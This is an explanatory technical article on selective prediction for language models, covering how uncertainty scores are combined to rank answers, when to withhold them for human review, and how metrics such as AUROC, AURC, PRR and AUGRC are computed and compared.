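# Combining uncertainty scores to rank language model answers and decide which to withhold

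## Ranking answers and declining the doubtful ones

A language model that answers medical questions gets some of them wrong, so a clinic may want a clinician to review the doubtful answers before a patient acts on them. In selective prediction, also called abstention or classification with a reject option, the system computes an answer to every question and scores how likely that answer is to be wrong. If the score is low enough, the system gives the answer; otherwise it withholds the answer and passes the question to a person. The idea is older than language models. The short history in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with C. K. Chow's 1970 work and includes El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 made the trade-off between errors and unanswered questions a subject of study in its own right.

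The usefulness of the arrangement depends almost entirely on the score. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) compares two clinical triage models with the same accuracy. One assigns low confidence to most of its errors, so staff can set those cases aside for a clinician. The other assigns as much confidence to its errors as to its correct predictions, so a life-threatening case can end up in the queue behind a routine one. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* describes a more specific design, in which a case goes to a human counsellor as "pending review" when the model's probability for its prediction falls below a threshold.

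A system that abstains too readily holds back sound recommendations and delays care, as *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* points out. People also have to review the withheld answers. *Show Your Work*, on the processing of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, recommends the method for tasks where a wrong label has serious consequences and people have time to check what the model leaves undecided.

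### The rule, coverage and selective risk

Call the question $x$ and the system's answer $f(x)$. An uncertainty score $r(x)$ is a number that should be higher when $f(x)$ is more likely to be wrong, and a threshold $t$ is the highest score the operator will tolerate. The rule is:

answer if $r(x) \le t$, and withhold the answer otherwise.

Many papers use a confidence score, which is an uncertainty score with the sign reversed, and the system answers when the score is high enough.

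Two quantities describe what the rule does. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives:

$$\text{coverage} = P(r(x) \le t), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(f(x)\ \text{is wrong} \mid r(x) \le t).$$

If answers can earn partial credit, or some errors are worse than others, an average loss replaces the error rate. Suppose a system has answered five questions, with uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.70, and the third and fifth answers are wrong. Four thresholds give the following results.

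| Threshold $t$ | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 25% |
| 1.00 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 40% |

A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but tightening it from 0.40 to 0.20 raises the risk because the score ranks a wrong answer (0.20) ahead of a right one (0.35). If it had ranked those two the other way round, the system could have answered three questions with no errors. The bottom row would be the same under any score, because the score affects only which answers the system gives, not what they are.

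An operator picks $t$ using questions with known answers. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a study of biomedical question answering, sets its thresholds on the training questions so that the system would answer the top 75%, 50% or 25% of the ranked list. The same threshold can let through a somewhat different share of answers on new questions, so the study reports the actual coverage alongside the accuracy.

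A model can also decline to answer by itself choosing an "abstain" option when the prompt offers one, and *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tests medical models this way. A threshold on a score keeps the decision outside the model, and the operator can make the system more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

"Ranking" here means ordering answers to different questions from least to most likely to be wrong. Choosing the best of several answers to one question is a separate task and can need a separate score. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish scores for a question together with a particular answer from scores for the question alone. A score for the question alone gives every candidate answer to that question the same value, so it cannot help anyone choose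 among them. It may still be good at ranking easy questions above hard ones, which is what matters for selective prediction.

### Chow's rule

Chow's result gives the best possible version of this rule. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and withholding an answer has a loss of $c$, between 0 and 1. Write $e(x)$ for the true probability that the answer to $x$ is wrong. Giving the answer then has an expected loss of $e(x)$, while withholding it always has a loss of $c$. The best policy is therefore to answer when $e(x)$ is at most $c$ and to withhold otherwise, though either choice is equally good when $e(x) = c$. If a clinician's review is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the system should withhold every answer with more than a one-in-ten chance of being wrong.

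This version requires someone to choose $c$. A review might take minutes of staff time while an error might harm a patient, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. An operator can avoid choosing $c$ by setting a tolerable selective risk and maximizing coverage, or by fixing the coverage and minimizing risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all of these formulations lead to the same strategy, a threshold on the true expected loss, and differ only in the threshold's value.

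For a given coverage, a threshold on the error probability $e(x)$ minimizes the expected number of errors. If a system answers a question with a 30% chance of error and withholds its answer to one with a 10% chance, answering the second instead of the first lowers the expected number of errors without changing coverage. The system can repeat such swaps until every answer it gives is at least as likely to be correct as every answer it withholds, which is the same as applying a threshold on $e(x)$.

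The argument uses nothing about $e(x)$ except its order. Franc and colleagues make this precise with what they call a proper uncertainty score, which is any score $s$ such that

$$e(x) < e(x') \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) < s(x')$$

for every pair of questions $x$ and $x'$. (They state it for expected loss, which equals the error probability when every error costs 1.) Such a score could run from 0 to 1 or from −500 to 3. With a suitable threshold, it selects the same answers as the true probability would.

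In practice, $e(x)$ is unknown and every score only approximates it. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, stress that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact. They describe a two-class classifier whose estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low for the other in the region where the classes overlap. A single threshold then accepts doubtful cases from the first class and rejects sound ones from the second, and no value of the threshold can correct both errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class, which in effect reorders the cases. A medical system would have the same problem if its uncertainty score were too low on questions about drug doses and too high on those about anatomy.

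When a question has a settled answer, the system's answer is either right or wrong, so a 10% chance of being wrong reflects the limited information behind the score. If a score uses only one number from the model, it can at best reflect how often answers with that number are wrong. More information can separate questions that looked alike before, so the best achievable ranking improves or stays the same.

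### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match the actual rates of success: of the answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% are right. People often treat calibration as the mark of a trustworthy score, but for deciding which answers to withhold it is a different property from good ranking. Take a calibrated score and halve every confidence:

- Before: answers with confidence 0.90 are right 90% of the time, and answers with confidence 0.60 are right 60% of the time.
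- After: the same answers have confidences 0.45 and 0.30, and are still right 90% and 60% of the time.

The stated probabilities are now badly wrong, but the order of the answers is unchanged. An operator can lower the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.4, and the system will withhold the same answers as before.

A score can also be perfectly calibrated on average yet give no basis for withholding one answer before another. This happens when a model is right on 70% of questions and every answer gets a score of 0.7. Eusebi and colleagues use a constant score like this to explain why they judge their method by its ranking, even though their paper's title refers to calibration. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) states that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction.

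Recalibrating a score often doesn't improve how it ranks answers, because any correction that rescales the scores but keeps their order leaves the ranking unchanged. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) makes this point about the usual practice of adjusting a model's probabilities after training. Calibration still matters when people or rules rely on the probabilities themselves. Chow's rule with a stated penalty needs real probabilities for its threshold of one in ten to be meaningful, and a clinician who reads "90% confident" next to an answer will take the number at face value.

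### Tokens, softmax and hidden states

The uncertainty scores come from inside the language model, which generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and one of those tokens is added to the answer. A ten-token answer therefore produces ten probability distributions, and there is no obvious way to turn them into one score for the whole answer.

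The probabilities start out as raw numbers called logits, one per token, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}.$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can apply softmax to the logits of the option letters alone. If A, B, C and D have logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The model's choice is A, with a maximum softmax probability of 0.81. Maximum softmax probability is the most common confidence score for multiple-choice questions.

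Temperature scaling, a popular method of recalibration, divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax. This keeps the same top option within each question but can change how answers to different questions rank, so the rule that recalibration preserves rankings does not always hold. Suppose two questions have three options each, one with logits 1, 0 and −10 and the other with 1.5, 0 and 0. Their maximum softmax probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.69. With $T = 0.5$ they become about 0.88 and 0.91, so the second answer now ranks as safer. This change in order cannot happen when every question has only two options.

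The model passes each token through a stack of layers before computing the logits. Each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for each token position. In the usual design, every layer adds its contribution to a running total, and the model computes the logits from the state after the last layer. The maximum softmax probability omits much of the information in that state because it is a single number, while the state typically contains thousands.

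### Two kinds of score, and why combine them

One way to approximate the probability of error is to treat the model's probabilities as the true probabilities of each option being correct. If they were, 1 minus the maximum softmax probability would equal $e(x)$, and thresholding it would be Chow's rule. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities, and it needs questions with known answers only to set the threshold. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) studied scores of this type in medicine in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*.

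But a token probability measures how likely the model is to produce a piece of text, which can differ from how likely a diagnosis is to be right. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) make this objection in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*: "next-word probability is not pre ...". Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate, before a test, that the patient has the disease. A model that would write "heart attack" half the time and "myocardial infarction" the other half gives each wording a probability of only one half, although both name the same diagnosis. A model can also give a high probability to a phrase that is common but wrong for this patient.

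The other way is to learn the probability of error from examples. This involves marking the language model's answers to many questions right or wrong, then fitting a small model to predict the marks from whatever signals are available. The small model is called a trained estimator, or a probe if it reads the hidden states. Franc and colleagues show that regressing the loss on the inputs recovers the true expected loss, given unlimited data and a flexible enough estimator. In practice, estimators are trained on a few hundred or a few thousand marked answers from particular sets of questions, and what they learn may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

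The argument for combining the two is that they have different weaknesses. Any score that relies on output probabilities will rate a confident mistake as safe, while the hidden states may contain some sign of the error. An estimator that uses hidden states may fail on unfamiliar questions where the output probabilities are still somewhat informative. *When Evidence Conflicts* targets confident mistakes. Its detector takes the model's confidence, other measures of uncertainty, and numerical summaries of the question and the retrieved documents, and learns to recognise wrong answers that the model gave with a confidence above 0.7. Eusebi and colleagues use the maximum softmax probability to adjust the weight of each internal signal, reasoning that an irregularity inside the model means more when the model is confident than when it is already unsure.

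A combiner is a rule or fitted model that turns several scores into one. If it output the true probability of error given all its inputs, it would rank answers at least as well as any single input does. A real combiner has to estimate that probability or use a fixed formula instead, so it can rank answers worse than one of its input scores does.

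## How a ranking is measured

To compare two scores, researchers take questions with known answers, order the model's answers by each score, and summarize each order in one number. Several such numbers are in use, and they can disagree about which score is better. Ten answers are enough to show this. Seven are right and three are wrong, and two scores order them from most to least confident:

- Score A puts the wrong answers at places 1, 9 and 10.
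- Score B puts the wrong answers at places 5, 7 and 8.

### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one. A tie counts as half. For an uncertainty score $r$,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{right}} < r_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{right}} = r_{\text{wrong}}).$$

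A perfect order gives 1 and a random order gives 0.5 on average.

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under score A, no right answer comes before the wrong one at place 1, but all seven come before those at places 9 and 10, so 14 pairs are in the correct order. Under score B, four right answers come before the wrong one at place 5, and five come before each of those at places 7 and 8, which also makes 14. Both scores have an AUROC of 14/21, or 0.667.

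AUROC gives every pair the same weight, wherever it falls in the list. It also doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. If each wrong answer appeared twice, the error rate would rise from 30% to 46%, but the AUROC would stay at 0.667. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) count this as a fault, because a system can avoid errors by answering better as well as by withholding better. This fault matters less when comparing two scores for the same answers.

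### The risk-coverage curve and its area

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold loosens. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) treats this curve as the full performance profile of a system that can abstain. The table shows the curve for both scores and for a perfect ranking, which puts all three wrong answers last.

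| Answers kept | Errors, A | Risk, A | Errors, B | Risk, B | Risk, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 2 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
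| 10 | 3 | 0.300 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Mean (AURC) | | 0.324 | | 0.166 | 0.065 |

AURC is the area under this curve. With $n$ answers, Eusebi and colleagues compute it as the mean of the selective risks at the $n$ possible coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k, \qquad R_k = \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident answers}}{k}.$$

A lower AURC is better. Papers often multiply it by 100 or 1,000. By this measure, score B is almost twice as good as score A. Score A does worse than a random order, whose expected AURC equals the overall error rate, 0.300.

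The reason is the weight that AURC puts on confident errors. A wrong answer at place $p$ is among the $k$ most confident answers for every $k$ from $p$ to $n$, and each time it adds $1/k$ to the risk. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p+1} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With ten answers, an error at place 1 contributes 0.293 and an error at place 10 contributes 0.010. The mistake at the top of score A's list accounts for nine-tenths of its AURC. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weights and their limit for large samples. In that limit, an error on an answer has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of answers that are no more confident than that answer. The average weight is 1, but the weight grows without bound towards the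 top of the list. The paper also proves that an AURC computed from a finite sample is generally biased, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

But an operator who keeps eight of the ten answers releases one error under score A and three under score B. At that coverage, score A matches the perfect ranking, while score B does worse than withholding two answers at random. If the operator keeps only four answers, there is one error under score A and none under score B. A clinic with enough staff to review a fifth of the answers should therefore prefer score A, and one that wants to release only the safest two-fifths should prefer score B. The clinics can't make these choices from the areas alone. An operator who knows roughly what coverage the system will run at should compare the selective risk there, and use the areas to compare methods when the coverage is undecided.

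### Why AURC depends on the model's accuracy

AURC mixes the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the model. Even a perfect ranking has to include the wrong answers once coverage exceeds the share of right ones, so its AURC is above zero whenever the model makes errors. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives an approximation for a model with error rate $e$:

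$$\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} \approx e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

| Error rate | AURC, perfect ranking | AURC, random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 30% | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.500 | 0.347 |

For only ten answers, the exact value at a 30% error rate is 0.065, as in the earlier table. A perfect ranking of a model that is wrong 50% of the time has a worse AURC than a random ranking of a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

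The same paper introduced excess AURC, or E-AURC, to remove this effect:

$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}.$$

In the ten-answer example, E-AURC is 0.259 for score A and 0.101 for score B. A perfect ranking now gets 0 at any accuracy, but the value for a random ranking still depends on the model's accuracy, as the last column of the table shows. An E-AURC of 0.095 is no better than random for a model with 10% errors but quite good for one with 50%. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore divides E-AURC by the value a random ranking would get, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random at any accuracy.

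The subtraction and the division don't change which of two scores does better when both rank the same answers from the same model. They matter when a paper averages AURC over several models or datasets, because a change on a dataset with many errors can then outweigh a proportionally larger change on an easier one.

### Prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, starts from the quality of the answers the system keeps. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which applies it to programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, sets out the steps. The researcher sorts the outputs by uncertainty, drops the most uncertain share, and averages the quality of the rest. Repeating this for larger and larger shares gives a curve of quality against rejection rate. The area under the curve then goes on a scale between random and perfect rejection:

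$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{score}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}.$$

For answers that are either right or wrong, average quality is accuracy, so each area is 1 minus the corresponding AURC. Score A has a PRR of $(0.676 - 0.700)/(0.935 - 0.700) = -0.10$, and score B has a PRR of $(0.834 - 0.700)/(0.935 - 0.700) = 0.57$. PRR computed over the full range is 1 minus the normalized AURC from *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, and it weights confident errors just as heavily.

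Because of the scaling, *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers PRR for comparisons across datasets with different shares of right answers. PRR also works when outputs are graded on a scale, as they are in many tasks, whereas AUROC needs every answer marked right or wrong. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how much of a reference text an output reproduces in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice of counting an output as correct when its ROUGE-L exceeds a preset cut-off. A cut-off of 0.3 removes the difference between outputs graded 0 and 0.29, which both count as wrong, and between outputs graded 0.31 and 1, which both count as right. PRR needs no cut-off because it averages the grades of the outputs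 that remain. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses PRR to evaluate one method on multiple-choice accuracy, translation quality and the factual consistency of summaries.

Two different calculations are called PRR. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), the system passes rejected inputs to a person, and correct answers replace the model's own and still count in the average. When answers are marked right or wrong, this version equals $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$, which gives 0.33 for both score A and score B. That paper calls a score with a negative ratio "perverse", because it assigns more uncertainty to right answers than to wrong ones. The description does not fit the newer calculation, which drops rejected answers, because score A has a negative PRR there even though it puts two-thirds of the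 pairs in the correct order.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) reports both AUROC and PRR for an agent, a language model that carries out household tasks step by step in a text environment. A second model marked 2,411 of the agent's steps as correct or incorrect. One score, computed from the token probabilities of the chosen action, had an AUROC of 0.684 and a PRR of 0.399. Another, computed from the reasoning before the action, had almost the same AUROC, 0.682, but a PRR of 0.279. A difference like the one between score A and score B can therefore also occur outside a tiny example.

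### Where the rejection curve stops

Papers also differ in how much of the rejection curve they use. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* stops at 50% rejection, because withholding more than half the answers would be impractical for most real systems. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) mentions another reason to stop there, citing earlier reports that going past 50% produces artefacts in the evaluation. These probably arise because few answers remain at the far end, so one mistake can change the average a great deal. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) stops at 75%. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the first 10% of the curve on one dataset and the first 30% on another, to match the share of hallucinated outputs in each. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align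 with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the full range, so it has to assign a quality of 1 to the end point, where no answers remain.

The stopping point can decide which score wins. Computing PRR for the ten answers at each whole number of rejections gives:

| Rejection stops at | PRR, score A | PRR, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
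| 100% | −0.10 | 0.57 |

A PRR from one paper is therefore not comparable with a PRR from another unless both stop at the same place.

Ties cause a smaller problem. AUROC treats them symmetrically, but a risk-coverage or rejection curve needs some order for answers with equal scores, and if that order is arbitrary, part of the curve is too. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align* keeps tied answers in their original order. Ties can be common. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) plots semantic entropy, a measure of how far several sampled answers disagree in meaning, for one model on trivia questions. Many of the answers, both right and wrong, have a value at or near zero.

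### The generalized risk-coverage curve

Traub and colleagues think AURC is the wrong summary because selective risk describes only the answers a system has already decided to give. That is what a patient who has received an answer needs to know. For judging a score over all thresholds, they argue, the relevant quantity is the chance that any question, answered or withheld, leads to an undetected error. They call this generalized risk:

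$$\text{generalized risk} = \frac{\text{errors among the answers given}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, AUGRC, is the average of this quantity over coverage. The denominator is now the same at every coverage, so the weight of an error falls in equal steps from the top of the list to the bottom. With ten answers, an error at place 1 counts ten times as much as one at place 10, compared with 29 times under AURC. For right-or-wrong marks and accuracy $a$,

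$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Score A and score B both get $0.333 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.115$. The formula shows that AUGRC always improves when AUROC or accuracy improves and the other stays the same. AURC lacks this property. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Traub and colleagues found that one method had better accuracy and a better AUROC than another but a worse AURC. A few confident errors out of 446 caused this, and many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

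This is a good reason to distrust AURC when the reference answers contain mistakes. It is a weaker reason when the operator mainly fears confident errors, because AURC is more sensitive to them. When two scores rank the same set of answers, each marked right or wrong, AUGRC and AUROC agree on which score is better. AUGRC adds information when systems differ in accuracy or when some errors are more serious than others. Like AUROC, it cannot show that the first clinic should use score A and the second should use score B.

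### From a ranking to a threshold

To turn a ranking into a policy for withholding answers, the operator sets a confidence threshold using questions that were not used to train the score. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) uses the percentile of the confidences on those questions that corresponds to a given coverage. Piatrashyn and colleagues instead choose the threshold at which their agent would refer a set average number of decisions per task to a larger, more expensive model.

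For a target error rate $\alpha$, Phillips and colleagues take the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate among the answered held-out questions is at most $\alpha$. With the ten answers as held-out data and a target of 15%, this rule gives eight answers under score A and four under score B. With a target of 10%, it gives none under score A and still gives four under score B. A looser threshold sometimes lowers the selective risk, so the search has to check every threshold. Under score A, a search that began with the most confident answer and stopped at the first threshold that missed the target would leave every question unanswered. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes the same point about classifiers in general.

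The error rate on new questions will differ somewhat from the one on the held-out set. Target calibration error, or TCE, measures by how much. Phillips and colleagues set the threshold for each of a range of targets, measure the error rate $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ that results on separate test questions, and average the absolute differences:

$$\text{TCE} = \text{average over } \alpha \text{ of } \left|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha\right|.$$

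If targets of 5%, 10% and 15% lead to error rates of 9%, 11% and 14%, the TCE is 2 percentage points. The targets in the study run from 5% to 30%, and 30% is roughly the model's error rate when it never abstains.

TCE measures whether an operator who asks for 5% errors gets about 5%, which the area metrics don't measure. For Ministral 8B, one of the models in the study, no entropy-based score brought the error rate on biomedical questions below 15% at any useful coverage, and when the target was strict, the actual error rate stayed well above it. Adding a trained estimator of correctness lowered the minimum error rate. An AUROC for the whole set would not reveal this problem, because it averages over all pairs and the problem lies among the most confident answers.

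The TCE penalizes an error rate 3 points below target as much as one 3 points above, although only the second could harm a patient. It also does not account for coverage, so a policy that answers 5% of the questions can score as well as one that answers 60%. It is therefore best read next to the coverage at each target. When a threshold lets through no answers, Phillips and colleagues substitute the model's overall error rate, so they advise caution with results at very strict targets.

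### Certifying an error rate

An observed error rate at or below the target is weak evidence when few answers stand behind it. Score B made no mistakes in its first four answers, but a system with a true error rate of 47% would also get four in a row right about one time in thirteen. Geifman and El-Yaniv replace the observed rate with an upper limit on the true one. If a system makes $j$ errors in $m$ held-out answers, the limit $b$ is the error rate at which the chance of seeing $j$ or fewer errors is only $\delta$:

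$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{m}{i}\,b^{i}(1-b)^{m-i} = \delta.$$

The true error rate then exceeds $b$ with probability at most $\delta$. With no errors the sum has one term, and the equation becomes $(1-b)^m = \delta$. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires $0.95^m \le 0.05$. Since $0.95^{58} = 0.051$ and $0.95^{59} = 0.048$, this takes 59 answered questions without a mistake. One mistake raises the requirement to 93. Only answered questions count, so at 25% coverage the operator needs about 236 marked questions to obtain 59 answers.

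The figure of 59 holds for one threshold chosen in advance. If an operator tries many thresholds and keeps the best, one is more likely to pass by luck, and the calculation has to correct for this. *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking a model's written reasoning, does so by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds. With ten candidates, each has to meet the 5% limit with 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 answers without a mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv find their threshold by repeatedly halving the range, so 1,000 marked examples need only ten tests. On CIFAR-10, with a target of 1% errors and a 99.9% confidence level, their procedure answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

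*Learn then Test* (2021) extends the approach by treating the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests, again with exact binomial probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies the simpler rule of taking the smallest confidence threshold that controls the error rate. It works out how stable that threshold is when the data change slightly and uses the result to bound selective accuracy.

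These guarantees hold even when the score is poor, but a poor score leads to a threshold with low coverage or to no acceptable threshold. The guarantees also require new questions to come from the same source as the held-out ones. A later section covers what happens when they do not.

### What separates a real system from a perfect one

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines why real systems fall short of a perfect ranking. For a model with overall accuracy $a$, the best possible accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the accuracy the system achieves at the same coverage. In the ten-answer example, score A has a gap of 0.25 at 40% coverage and none at 80%, and score B has the reverse. The average gap over all coverages is the E-AURC.

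They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

| Source | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the answers | Errors that even the best possible classifier would make, because the input does not settle the answer | Repeated or cleaner labels |
| Limits of the model | Further errors the model makes because it falls short of that best classifier | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong set of answers | A score that reorders answers |
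| Sampling error | Chance variation from a finite evaluation set | More marked questions |
| Training and shift | Imperfect optimization, and differences between training data and data in use | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

Let $q(x)$ be the true probability that the model's answer to $x$ is right. The ranking term at a given coverage is the average of $q$ over the answers a perfect score would accept, minus its average over the answers the actual score accepts. When the language model is fixed, a combiner works by reducing this term.

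The sum of the five terms is an upper limit on the gap, not its exact value, and one change to a system can affect several terms. The published formula for the second term contains a mistake. When the possible answers are 0 and 1, it compares the probability that the model is right with the probability that the correct answer is 1. If the model always answers 1, these probabilities are equal and the term is zero, however poor the answers are. For such a model, if the correct answer is 1 only 40% of the time, the gap at 40% coverage is 0.6 but the terms sum to 0.4. The sum becomes an upper limit again if the second term measures how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier, as the paper's description of the term suggests.

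The experiments mostly vary one source of the gap at a time. On artificial data, more noise and weaker models each widened the gap. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling made the probabilities better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can reorder the answers, reduced it the most. The gap also grew with more severe corruption of the test images, and on cancer scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot describe their work on large language models as preliminary and leave open-ended text generation for future research.

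## Test datasets and how answers are marked right or wrong

AUROC, AURC and PRR are all calculated from answers that have already been marked. Researchers choose the test questions and how to compare the model's answers with reference answers. Either choice can change which uncertainty score performs best.

### The tasks

The items below are made up to show the form.

| Task | Datasets | Example item | Reference |
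|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | TriviaQA, SimpleQA | Which river flows through Vienna? | Danube |
| Reading comprehension | CoQA, DROP | A match report, then: how many goals did the home side score? | 3 |
| Multiple choice | MMLU | Which organ produces insulin? Options A to D | B |
| Mathematics | GSM8k, BigMath | A box holds 12 eggs. How many eggs are in 5 boxes? | 60 |
| Summaries | XSum, SamSum, CNN/DailyMail | A news article or a chat | A short summary |
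| Medical questions | PubMedQA, MedQUAD | What are the symptoms of anaemia? | A written explanation |
| Code | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | Write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list | Test cases |
| Long answers | Biographies, articles on rivers | Tell me about the Danube | A Wikipedia article |

The datasets differ in answer length and size. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) gives average reference answer lengths of about 4 tokens for TriviaQA, 30 for XSum and 129 for GSM8k, whose reference answers include the working. HumanEval has only 164 problems, according to *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), while TriviaQA has 95,000 question-answer pairs.

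A long answer usually mixes right and wrong claims, so researchers split it into factual claims and mark each one. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, asked models about the world's largest rivers and about edible mushrooms. The answers averaged about 32 claims each, and a language model compared every claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. The uncertainty score then ranks claims instead of whole answers.

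### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare when each uses its own prompts, test questions and marking. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced a software framework for computing uncertainty scores, and Vashurin and colleagues built a benchmark on it. The benchmark fixes the prompt format for each dataset, limits most test sets to 2,000 items, and reserves 1,000 training items for the scores that need them. It evaluates whole answers by PRR and single claims by AUROC and a related measure. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* describes, the software computes shared quantities, such as token probabilities and sampled answers, once per question, so all the scores for a question use the same model output.

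The benchmark paper lists 29 scores, including sequence probability (the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer), measures of disagreement among sampled answers, distances between hidden states, and the model's stated confidence. Some scores need the model's token probabilities or hidden states, and others need only its text.

No score was best in every case. Sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 on answers of one or two characters but only 0.26 on answers of more than 210 characters. A score based on whether sampled answers imply one another had PRRs of 0.64 and 0.63 on the same two groups. The groups differ in their tasks as well as their answer lengths, so length alone may not explain the drop, but a benchmark of mostly short answers would favour sequence probability.

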